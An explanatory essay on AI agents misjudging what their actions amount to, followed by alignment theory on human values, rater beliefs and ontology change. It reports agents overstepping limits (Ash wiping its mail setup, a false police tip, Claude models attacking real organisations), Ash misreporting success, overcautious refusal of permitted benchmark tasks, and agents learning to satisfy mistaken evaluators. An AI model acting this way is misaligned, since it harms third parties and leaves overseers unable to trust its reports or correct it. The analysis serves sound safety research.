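Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole mail setup. After confirming that she approved, Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software.

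Ash assumed that wiping the local setup would remove the email, but the provider kept its own copy. Ash did ask Natalie before doing something drastic, and it treated her approval as enough. But under a counts-as rule for permission, it matters who gives it, and Natalie didn't own the mail setup. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested that she change the password instead. They wanted to find out whether such failures happen at all, and their study doesn't estimate how often they do.

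The second incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies it as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

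The model seems to have treated the police tip form as practice material, although any submission there counts as information from a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions from Anthropic's report. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, or submitting personal data or anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to fill in and send forms. Most of these prohibitions cover actions that a model can recognise on the screen, but "destructive" is a human category, and the model had to decide for itself whether a made-up tip about a murder belonged in it.

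The third case is more serious. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents it then knew about closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, when it published an assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

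The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth involved different mistakes:

- Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake. In most reruns, though, it carried on.
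- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it from the exercise's network and because the fictional target had the same name.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the results as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the incident, when it was many hours into a task that depended on the answer. This is probably the clearest evidence in any of the incidents that a model can know a category and not apply it.

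Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in that test, so a misconfiguration can't explain every such case.

### Four versions of each task

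Incidents attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often an agent wrongly holds back. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures both wrongly acting and wrongly holding back. It starts from a harmful task and adds three versions with the same topic, tools and general workflow. The four versions differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it.

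In a pharmacy, for instance, the openly harmful version might be a request to leak patients' records to an outsider. The disguised version would describe the same transfer as a routine update for a partner. The easy permitted version would be a request to send a report to the pharmacy's own auditor, and the hard permitted version would be the same request in alarming language. An agent that judges its actions by what they amount to should treat the two permitted versions alike and block the disguised transfer, even though it sounds routine.

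The test suite has 1,000 of these families, or 4,000 tasks. Yang and colleagues ran 17 configurations on it: 14 models and three agent harnesses with a model inside. The table shows five of the models. The calibration module in the last column is a separate small model that Yang and colleagues trained to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action.

| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely | Both scores with the calibration module |
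|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 57.8% and 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 68.4% and 99.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% | 60.7% and 98.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% | Not tested |

Lack of skill is not the main cause of the low completion rates, at least for the better models. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 80.3% of tasks correctly across all four versions, counting refusals of harmful tasks as correct. If each version had the same number of scored runs, Claude must have completed at least 81% of the easy permitted tasks, even if it handled every harmful task correctly. It completed only 40.4% of the hard permitted tasks. Both permitted versions involve the same steps, so most of the difference has to come from the wording.

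That could simply be excess caution. An agent that is too cautious can tell the cases apart but demands too much reassurance before acting, whereas an agent with poor judgement can't tell them apart very well in the first place. Signal detection theory has a measure, called d′, that separates the two:

d′ = z(A) + z(S)

Here A is the share of authorised tasks that the agent completes, S is the share of unauthorised tasks that it handles safely, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If an agent becomes more willing to act, A rises and S falls, so d′ stays roughly the same, whereas better judgement raises d′.

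By this measure, the ordinary Qwen model scores about 1.6 and the uncensored version about 1.7. The uncensored version is far more willing to act but almost no better at telling the cases apart, which is why it mishandles a third of the unauthorised tasks. With the calibration module, the ordinary version rises to about 2.5, and GPT-5.5 goes from 2.0 to 2.8. These figures are rough, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to caution and scores near 100% depend on a handful of cases. Still, they suggest that making a model less cautious would not be enough, and that the module helps it tell the cases apart.

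On average across the ten configurations Yang and colleagues tested, the module raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points and safety on the disguised ones by 5.4 points. The module receives only the task, the names of the tools, and the agent's earlier reasoning and results, all of which the agent already had, so the agents often had enough information to do better. Training also mattered, since an untrained version raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7% but cut its safety score on the disguised tasks to 87.6%.

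Even with the trained module, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four versions fell by 3.9 points. Yang and colleagues trained the module on different task families from those in the test, but both sets were built around the same principle, so the module may have partly learned the style of these tasks. It might help less with a real pharmacy's requests.

Human annotators checked the construction of 2,787 families, a larger pool than the 1,000 in the test. The families passed the checks 97.0% to 99.7% of the time, and annotators confirmed the intended contrast between the disguised harmful version and the hard permitted one in 98.0% of judgements. The scoring is less well validated. A language model simulates the tools, and other language models grade each run from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness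 and 96.7% for risk. Agreement on passing and failing could be quite a bit lower, because scores of 1 and 2 are within one point of each other but only the 2 is a pass.

### Predicting what a click will do

AgentBoundary tests two abilities together, because an agent has to predict what an action would do and then decide whether to take it. WebGuard, a 2025 dataset of website actions, tests the first more directly by asking models to predict an action's outcome. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, report that leading models predicted correctly less than 60% of the time and, without dedicated safeguards, caught less than 60% of the high-risk actions.

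It is hard for an agent to predict what a button on a web page will do, because the effect can depend on things the page doesn't show. "Continue" might open another form or place an order. An agent that has seen thousands of checkout pages in training may still not know whether this shop charges the card at this step. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but even a better model can't read a fact that isn't on the page. It would have to recognise that it doesn't know, then look for the shop's terms or ask the user.

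### Grading by the final database

Most agent benchmarks check what the agent left behind, not its own account of what its actions amount to. The usual model is τ-bench, which compares the final database with one correct database. Its designers wrote down the correct changes for each task and worded the task so that no other final database could be right.

This method lets the agent take any route, and the comparison is exact, takes little compute, and doesn't require a language model to grade the result. It is hard to think of a better test for the exchange of a water bottle. But the method works because the designers did the translation in advance, when they decided which database state counts as a satisfied customer.

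Grading by the final state also misses some behaviour completely. Reading a record doesn't change it, so an agent could look through other customers' orders and still get full marks. Many of the forbidden calls in the GAP benchmark were reads of this kind. A blocked attempt doesn't change the database either, so a grader that checked only account balances would miss a forbidden transfer that the bank had blocked. On the requests that needed some arithmetic, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed them in 41% when it didn't.

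An agent can also pass a test by doing nothing. If the right response to a request is to refuse it, the database should end up unchanged. Koch and Wellbrock cite a checklist for agent benchmarks whose developers found that design choices can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Their examples included τ-bench, which counted empty responses as successes.

Someone also has to choose which database the grader inspects. A grader that inspected Ash's local mail setup would have found no email and passed Ash, while one that inspected the provider's server would have failed it. Yang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having their judges read every tool call as well as the final state, but they then have to rely on those judges.

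In 2025, Barres and colleagues released τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with new tasks set at a telephone company's help desk. The simulated customer also has tools, such as the phone's mobile data switch. The agent can't press the switch, so it has to talk the customer through it. For these tasks, the grader checks conditions such as whether the customer's connection now works. Agents did noticeably worse when they had to guide a customer than when they had all the tools themselves.

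In requirements engineering terms, the designers moved the requirement outwards, from the company's records to the customer's phone, and the agent now depends on an expectation about what another person will do. The phone is still simulated, so a program can still read its state, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a patient took the right tablets.

### Caution, missing facts, weak capability or a failed translation

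When an agent misjudges what an action amounts to, the transcript alone rarely shows why. Changing one thing and running the agent again is more informative, because the possible explanations predict different results.

If the agent lacked a fact, supplying it should change what the agent does. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. So the model could recognise that the attack was unauthorised when prompted to consider the question, but it almost never did so unprompted. In ordinary use, nobody will be adding such clues to an agent's inputs.

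The same treatment had little effect on Mythos 5. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Several times, on finding such signs, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the systems were real. This is hard to call a mistaken translation, because the model had considered the correct one and found that it didn't change the plan. Anthropic calls this recklessness. It is one of the cases in which an agent has a fair idea of what it is doing and does it anyway, and a better description of the world might not have stopped it.

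In a simulated copy of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether the 30% reflects bad judgement or recognition that they were in a test.

Weak capability only partly explains these results. It may explain those of SmolLM3-3B, a very small model that completed 4.6% of AgentBoundary's risky-looking authorised tasks and did badly on the rest too. Among the larger models, size is a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3.5-397B has over ten times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, yet it completed fewer of these tasks and was less safe on the disguised ones. Results also varied with the harness. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks in Codex,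 a coding harness, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes an agent to keep acting until the task is complete.

A failed translation is the best explanation when an agent has the facts and the skill and isn't too timid, but still puts the action in the wrong category. The calibration module made agents better at telling the two kinds of task apart without adding any facts, which suggests that such failures are fairly common in AgentBoundary. Ash may be another example, since most current models could probably explain that wiping a mail program doesn't delete the messages on the provider's server. The missing deletion tool explains why Ash looked for another way, but not why it reported success without checking the mailbox.

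The published facts fit more than one explanation for the police tip. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, its instructions didn't mention police forms, and it may have treated the exercise as pretend. Anthropic could narrow this down by running the model many times on a harmless copy of the page, with and without a line stating that detectives read every tip. If the line stopped the false tips, the model had been missing a fact that most people would have assumed without being told.

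## Values that depend on things nobody observes

What people value often depends on facts that nobody can supply because nobody knows them. A patient cares about having the tablets she needs, but the order's status, the courier's report and even the label on the bottle could all be wrong about whether she has them. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most human values depend on such facts. He considered this the main conceptual obstacle to building AI systems that do what people want. A "pointer" here is the link between an idea in someone's head and the thing in the world it refers to, if there is one.

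### Ranking worlds from pictures

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI tries to find out what someone wants by showing her pictures from several possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. She would much prefer a world without the genocide, but the pictures probably don't show it, so she ranks the two worlds about the same. A few other worlds come with news footage of mass graves, and she ranks those low. From these answers, the AI could learn that she objects to mass graves in the news, and it would then favour worlds where nobody reports the killings.

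The AI in this example isn't hiding anything. It would have no reason to point out the graves unless it already knew they mattered to her. The same problem could arise at a pharmacy if a manager rates the agent's past orders and marks down the ones that drew complaints. His ratings would fit both the goal of getting patients their tablets and the goal of preventing complaints.

The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work for an ideal reasoner but not for real people, because they can't work out everything an action leads to and their beliefs may be too inaccurate to predict it. Some actions don't fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's. A patient choosing between two sequences of function calls would first need to know what each would bring about, and she was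 relying on the agent for that translation.

### The pointers problem, premise by premise

One can set out Wentworth's argument like this:

1. People value actual states of the world, not their own estimates of those states.
2. In a person's model of the world, these states are mostly latent variables.
3. Some of these variables may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world.
4. She never works out the values of many of them.
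5. For some of them, no data she could collect would settle the value.
6. Therefore, an AI that is to act on her values needs a rule for what her variables correspond to outside her own model, and her behaviour and judgements don't supply one.

A patient who wants long-acting tablets but has a bottle of short-acting ones does not have what she wants, even if she believes they are long-acting and is satisfied. This is the point of premise 1. People sometimes want peace of mind itself, so the premise isn't true of every value, but it only has to be true of some important ones for the argument to work.

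For premise 2, Wentworth models the person as an ideal decision-maker. She has a causal model with variables *X* and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *u* is her utility function, E is the average according to her own model, and do(*a*) means that she takes action *a*. She observes very few of the variables in *X*. She sees patterns of light and infers trees, cars and other people.

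She can also maximize this average without learning the true value of *u*(*X*). Wentworth's example is paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would be unhappy if they left your name off, but you might never find out. He arrived at this idea while reading about the economics of firms, where it can be impossible to tell, even afterwards, who made a mistake.

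Ghosts illustrate premise 3. If someone wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, she wants them to actually be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. Wentworth does not think that all latent variables are like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict the next, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. "The patient has her medicine" seems much more like the tree case than the ghost case. There is still little worked mathematics for telling the two kinds of concept apart, and in June 2026 *A Test Suite for Concepts* described a shortage of precise, concrete examples.

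Premise 4 follows from how people make decisions. Suppose a person's utility is a sum, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + …, and her choice affects only *X*₃. She can compare her options using *f*₃ alone. Wentworth calls this lazy evaluation, after a programming technique that computes a value only when it is needed. It explains how she can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him, but it also means her choices contain no information about how much she cares.

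The pharmacy offers a modest case of premise 5, since nobody can recover whether a patient swallowed a particular tablet last March.

### Why watching her choices is not enough

The difficulty goes deeper than human error, as a short calculation shows. Let *o* be everything the person observes before she acts, and define a second utility function:

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, do(*a*)]

The function *u*′ depends only on what the patient sees and does, but it has the same average as *u* for every action. A person who maximizes *u*′ therefore makes the same choices as one who maximizes *u*, so watching a patient's choices can't reveal whether she cares about her tablets or about the sights and messages that usually go with having them.

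The difference matters when somebody else can influence what she observes. An agent could maximize *u*′ just by sending her a convincing delivery notice, but to maximize *u* it would have to get her the tablets.

An AI that uses a person's model of the world to help her inherits her mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables she cares about.

Language models probably ease the second half of this dilemma. A model trained on human writing very likely has an internal representation of whether a patient has her medicine. But training still has to reward the agent for her having it, and not for something that usually accompanies it, such as the manager's belief that she has it. If the rewards come from the manager's ratings, they follow his belief even when he is wrong.

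### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) express part of the problem in linear algebra. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate the systems' behaviour and making highly rated behaviour more likely. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it a good rating because it seemed to be holding the ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

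They propose treating each rating as a judgment of the behaviour the rater thought she saw. If the developers know she believed the hand was holding the ball, her rating is evidence that grasping is good, not a reason to encourage hovering in front of the ball.

The formal version has these parts:

- A trajectory ξ is the full sequence of states and actions, including whatever nobody saw.
- The ontology λ assigns each trajectory a vector of feature strengths, λ(ξ), which records how far each thing the person cares about is present.
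- The reward vector *R* contains how much she likes or dislikes each feature.
- The value of a trajectory is the dot product *G*(ξ) = λ(ξ) · *R*. That is, one multiplies each feature's strength by its reward and adds up the results.
- From an observation *o*, the person forms a vector of believed features, ε(*o*), and her rating is ε(*o*) · *R*.

This λ is very close to a translation as defined earlier. Lang and Forré do not require the person to be able to compute λ. "This proof is correct" could be one of her features even if she couldn't check the proof. So ε can differ from λ because she sees too little, or because she doesn't understand what she sees.

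Suppose the developers know λ, ε and the ratings, and want to work out *R*. Several reward vectors may fit the ratings. If *R* and *R*\* both fit, their difference *D* = *R*\* − *R* satisfies ε(*o*) · *D* = 0 for every observation *o*, so it doesn't affect the ratings. It can still change the value of a trajectory ξ, by λ(ξ) · *D*. The **ambiguity** is the set of all such changes. When the ambiguity is zero, the model is **complete**, and every reward vector that fits the ratings gives the same value to every trajectory.

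Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of believed vectors ε(*o*). So the rater can be wrong about what she sees, as long as her beliefs are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur.

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The feature vectors she believes the stories have are linearly independent, so her four ratings (−3, 1, 0 and 4) determine her reward vector, (−2, 2, 1, −1). She likes non-linear and scary stories, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons.

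### A false delivery record in two features

The pharmacy example needs only two features: the order's status is "delivered", and the patient has her medicine. The manager rates orders by looking at the database, and whenever the status is "delivered", he believes both features are present.

| What happened | True features λ | Believed features ε | Rating | Value if *R* = (1, 0) | Value if *R* = (0, 1) |
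|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status "delivered", patient has medicine | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Status "delivered", patient has no medicine | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Status "in progress", patient has no medicine | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward vector (1, 0) describes someone who cares only about the status, and (0, 1) describes someone who cares only about the medicine. Both produce the same ratings, but the first assigns the false record a reward of 1 and the second assigns it 0. An agent trained on (1, 0) would have no reason to prefer delivering the medicine to just changing the status, which is much quicker.

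The ratings establish only that *R*₁ + *R*₂ = 1. The value of a false record is *R*₁, which could be any number. With *R* = (3, −2), a false record would be worth three times as much as a real delivery, and *R* would still fit the manager's ratings perfectly.

Now suppose someone phones a patient whose order is marked as delivered and learns that she has received nothing. After this audit, the manager correctly believes (1, 0) and rates the case 0. This gives a second equation, *R*₁ = 0, so *R* must be (0, 1). The second equation removes the ambiguity because the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) are independent, so any combination of the two features is a weighted sum of them.

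A single audited case is enough here, even if the manager still believes every other false record. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a reviewer overlooks a security hole in one program. Her ratings then fit a reward vector that gives credit for security holes. If she spots a hole in another program, the ambiguity disappears, although she still misjudges the first one.

This works only because the learner knows which records the manager misread. Suppose a simpler learner assumes that he always sees the true features. It finds that he rated both false records, (1, 0), and real deliveries, (1, 1), as 1, so it concludes with no ambiguity that *R* = (1, 0). Audits help this learner only gradually. If auditors catch one false record in ten and the manager rates those 0, false records have an average rating of 0.9. The learner then arrives at (0.9, 0.1) and still values a false record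 almost as much as a delivery.

Prior knowledge can replace the audit. If a developer assumes that patients don't care about the status for its own sake, so that *R*₁ = 0, the ordinary ratings are enough. Similarly, in one version of Alice's example, three stories suffice because the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. The assumption seems safe for the pharmacy, but the developer has to think of it and specify by hand the part of the patient's values that couldn't be learned from the ratings.

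An agent can also remove ambiguity by asking questions, provided the person knows the answers. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent never asks before acting, its expected errors grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the upper bound on those errors. With 100 ambiguous refills, three questions per refill would lower the bound to between 12 and 13 errors. An agent could ask a patient whether she prefers to collect her tablets, but she can't say whether a parcel she hasn't opened contains the right ones.

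### A stand-in for the person's own features

Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so the developers can't write down her λ and ε. Lang and Forré ask when a different model could stand in for hers. A stand-in **covers** her model if, for every reward vector she might have, the stand-in has a reward vector that gives the same values to all trajectories and the same ratings to all observations. If the stand-in is also complete, the developers can use it to infer her values correctly without knowing her model. But its ambiguity may be larger than her model's, so completeness can be harder to achieve.

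One way to get coverage is a **linear ontology translation**, a matrix Ψ that converts the stand-in's features (marked with a hat) into the person's, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ. It must also convert beliefs correctly, so that Ψε̂(*o*) = ε(*o*) for every observation *o*.

Suppose the pharmacy's AI distinguishes tablets that a courier brought from tablets that the patient collected herself. It has three features: status "delivered", brought by courier, and collected. The manager has only the original two. For any one order, the patient gets her tablets by at most one of the two routes, so the matrix is simple:

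| | Status "delivered" | Brought by courier | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status "delivered"** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Patient has medicine** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the manager sees a "delivered" status, the stand-in's believed features should be (1, 1, 0), which Ψ converts to (1, 1), as required. But suppose the van's location shows the AI that the courier never arrived, and the AI includes this in its model of the manager's beliefs. The believed features are then (1, 0, 0), which Ψ converts to (1, 0). The manager doesn't believe this, so the translation of beliefs fails. A good stand-in has to represent both what happened and which parts of it the rater missed.

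To build one, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. There is some evidence, including work that converts activations into features people can interpret, that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Developers would fit a reward vector to the ratings using the model's activations when it is given only what the rater saw, then apply the same vector to its activations when it is given the full trajectory.

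It is hard to get the model to represent the rater's beliefs instead of its own. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and had not tested it. Even if a model can write what a manager would believe, its activations may still represent its own, better-informed beliefs.

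### How accurate the belief model has to be

A natural objection is that nobody can model an evaluator's beliefs this well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that such methods need hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to open-ended agent tasks. This is a fair criticism of Lang's earlier work, which represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of states. Using an AI model's activations is meant to avoid specifying beliefs by hand, but it hasn't yet been clearly shown to work.

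Belief modelling is more practical in narrow settings. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) studies people teaching rules to a card-sorting program. The program looks for signs that the teacher is mistaken about what it has learned, and corrects the teacher. But those rules have only a few parts, whereas a pharmacy manager could be wrong about almost anything.

How accurately the learner must know the manager's beliefs depends a good deal on the evidence. Suppose there are no audits, and the manager is certain of one courier's reports but only 70% confident in another's. He rates their "delivered" orders 1 and 0.7. A learner that knows these confidence levels can solve the two equations to get *R* = (0, 1). If it mistakes the 70% for 80%, it gets (−0.5, 1.5), and the agent would then prefer to deliver tablets and leave the status blank. If it makes an error of the same size about an audited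 case, by assuming the manager still sees a 10% chance that the patient has her tablets when he knows she doesn't, it gets roughly (−0.11, 1.11). So audits are useful partly because they make the rater's beliefs easy to know.

His beliefs can also change. After one audit reveals a false record, he will probably trust the next "delivered" status less, so a model of his beliefs from before the audit would be out of date.

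Training an agent to report honestly is also harder when its evaluator is predictable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, a sufficiently capable agent learns to give the answers the evaluator would believe.

### Values that don't add up

The dot product adds each feature's contribution separately, but people's values often depend on combinations of features. The manager might consider a false record worse than no record, because the pharmacy stops looking for the parcel. Suppose he rates the audited case −1 instead of 0. The equations then give *R* = (−1, 2), which makes an unrecorded delivery worth 2, twice as much as a correctly recorded one. He would probably value it at about 0.9, since the patient has her tablets and only the paperwork is missing.

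Adding a third feature for cases where the status is "delivered" but the patient does not have her medicine solves this. The reward vector (0.1, 0.9, −1.1) then gives the right value in each case. But the learner must now estimate three numbers, so it needs a third kind of case, such as an order that arrived without anyone updating the status.

With enough features, linearity is hardly a restriction. Lang and Forré show that ordinary reward functions fit their framework if every possible transition between states counts as a feature, but then the ratings must determine far more numbers. At the other extreme, a model could have a single feature called "goodness", but using it would require already knowing what the person values. The useful models are somewhere in between. Lang and Forré leave non-linear values to future work.

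A more serious limitation remains even if the ratings have established that *R* = (0, 1). For the next order, the agent still has to know whether the patient has her medicine, but it has only a status and a message from the courier. The framework assumes that the learned value function can read the whole trajectory, which Lang and Forré acknowledge may be unrealistic in complex environments. Someone could find *R* without an audit by asking the manager how he would rate an imaginary case where the record is false. His answer would show what he values, but computing λ for a real order would still require the facts about the courier and the bottle.

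### Who decides what counts as having medicine

Abram Demski, from whose earlier writing Wentworth took the word "pointers", distinguished several problems in 2021 that people tend to discuss together:

| Problem | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | The patient can't evaluate everything her treatment leads to, so someone must define what it would mean to evaluate it better |
| Compressed pointers | The developers tell the agent to help with whatever she wants, without listing what that is |
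| Identifiability | Her choices and ratings fit several different sets of values |
| Ontology mismatch | The agent's model has no variable for something she cares about |
| Manipulation | The agent changes her wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy |

Lang and Forré mostly address identifiability. Demski thinks that Wentworth's argument is mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in.

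His own example of a mismatch is depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all the symptoms and the links between them, with no separate variable for depression. If a woman asks it to cure her depression, it shouldn't try to convince her that she is cured. It would also be less useful to her if it used her simpler model, in which depression is a single condition.

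Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may not be a good one, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of using the best translation available. He also doubts that a person should accept a translation just because it scores well on some general measure of faithfulness, since she has preferences about how to deal with a mismatch.

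He would start from her beliefs about the AI. She should have good reason to think its estimate of her depression follows the true value. It isn't enough for its estimate to agree with hers, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her. She might reasonably trust the AI's estimate more than her own, as she might trust an eminent psychiatrist who had developed better treatments.

In Lang and Forré's terms, this is an objection to treating λ as given. Part of what the patient values is already in λ, because λ includes a decision about what counts as having her medicine. Suppose the pharmacy sends tablets from a different manufacturer, or a neighbour has the parcel and will bring it round tonight. A pharmacist might say that the patient has her medicine in both cases. If that manufacturer's tablets made her ill last year, she would disagree about the first. An audit wouldn't settle the disagreement,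 because everyone may agree on what is in the bottle and where it is.

The patient, the pharmacist and the agent would agree in most cases on what counts as a refill, so Demski's point matters less there. It matters more for categories such as consent or recovery, where two well-informed people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether the category applies. Wentworth accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle failed translations, but he still expected a general method to work for most variables.

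Demski also concludes that the AI should learn the person's prior as well as her values. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with before seeing the evidence, and Demski means the one she would endorse on reflection. If an AI became convinced that the moon was made of blue cheese, she could have good reason to distrust its plans even if it had exactly her utility function.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy asks how an AI could do better than the person if it shares the person's prior and the person already acts on it almost perfectly. She answers that the AI can observe and do different things, including running computations that the person can't. So an agent could weigh evidence just as the patient would and still notice a wrong prescription first, because it can compare the new order with the old one before the bottle leaves the pharmacy.

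## Carrying a goal over when the model of the world changes

An agent that notices more than the patient does may also come to model the world in different terms. Suppose the pharmacy agent's first model has only two states for an order, "received" and "not received", and the developers gave it the goal of getting each order into the first. The agent then learns a more detailed model, in which a parcel can be in the patient's hands, in a neighbour's hall or on the doorstep. Its goal still refers to "received", a state that the new model doesn't contain.

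When an agent replaces its ontology, its old goal may not be well defined in the new one. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Ontology identification is the wider problem of designing agents that keep their goals through such changes. The tutorial *Ontology identification* describes it as loading a goal into an agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers didn't foresee.

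De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. A developer could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, which don't depend on its model. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for the state of the world.

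### The diamond maximizer

The standard thought experiment comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. It imagines a program that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, where a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. This goal seems exact, unlike most human values, and the program has unlimited computing power, so neither vague values nor slow hardware can explain a failure.

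Two difficulties remain. The developers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. They may also not know how the agent's model represents one.

Arbital illustrates the difficulty of representation with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. Each explanation is a program that predicts the next input. The developers know what the predictions stand for, such as bits from a webcam, but not what the rest of the program represents. Even if the program contained a model of every atom, there would be no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. If the developers rewarded webcam images of diamonds instead, the agent could just hold pictures up to its webcam.

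Arbital describes a variant of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. It represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6.

This works until experiments reveal nuclear physics. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits the data is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imagined computer. Its actions would be hard to predict, but there is little reason to expect them to produce more diamonds.

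Arbital points out that the restriction on hypotheses works like a value. An agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that considers them possible but all equally good. In effect, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

A person would decide that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and had no candidate formula for it. It discusses several ways around the problem:

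| Proposal | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Write the goal in terms of today's physics | A later discovery could replace that physics too |
| Give the agent a map with several levels, so that "diamond" can stay while the physics beneath it changes | Nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even with unlimited computing power |
| Restrict the agent to models that developers can search, such as networks of variables with causal links | The network might represent the world only by simulating some other program that models it |
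| Search each new model for whatever fits a description of carbon | Developers have to guess how the model will represent carbon, and several things might fit |
| Define diamonds as whatever causes pictures labelled "diamond" | A very capable agent might conclude that a distant superintelligence is simulating it and causing the pictures |
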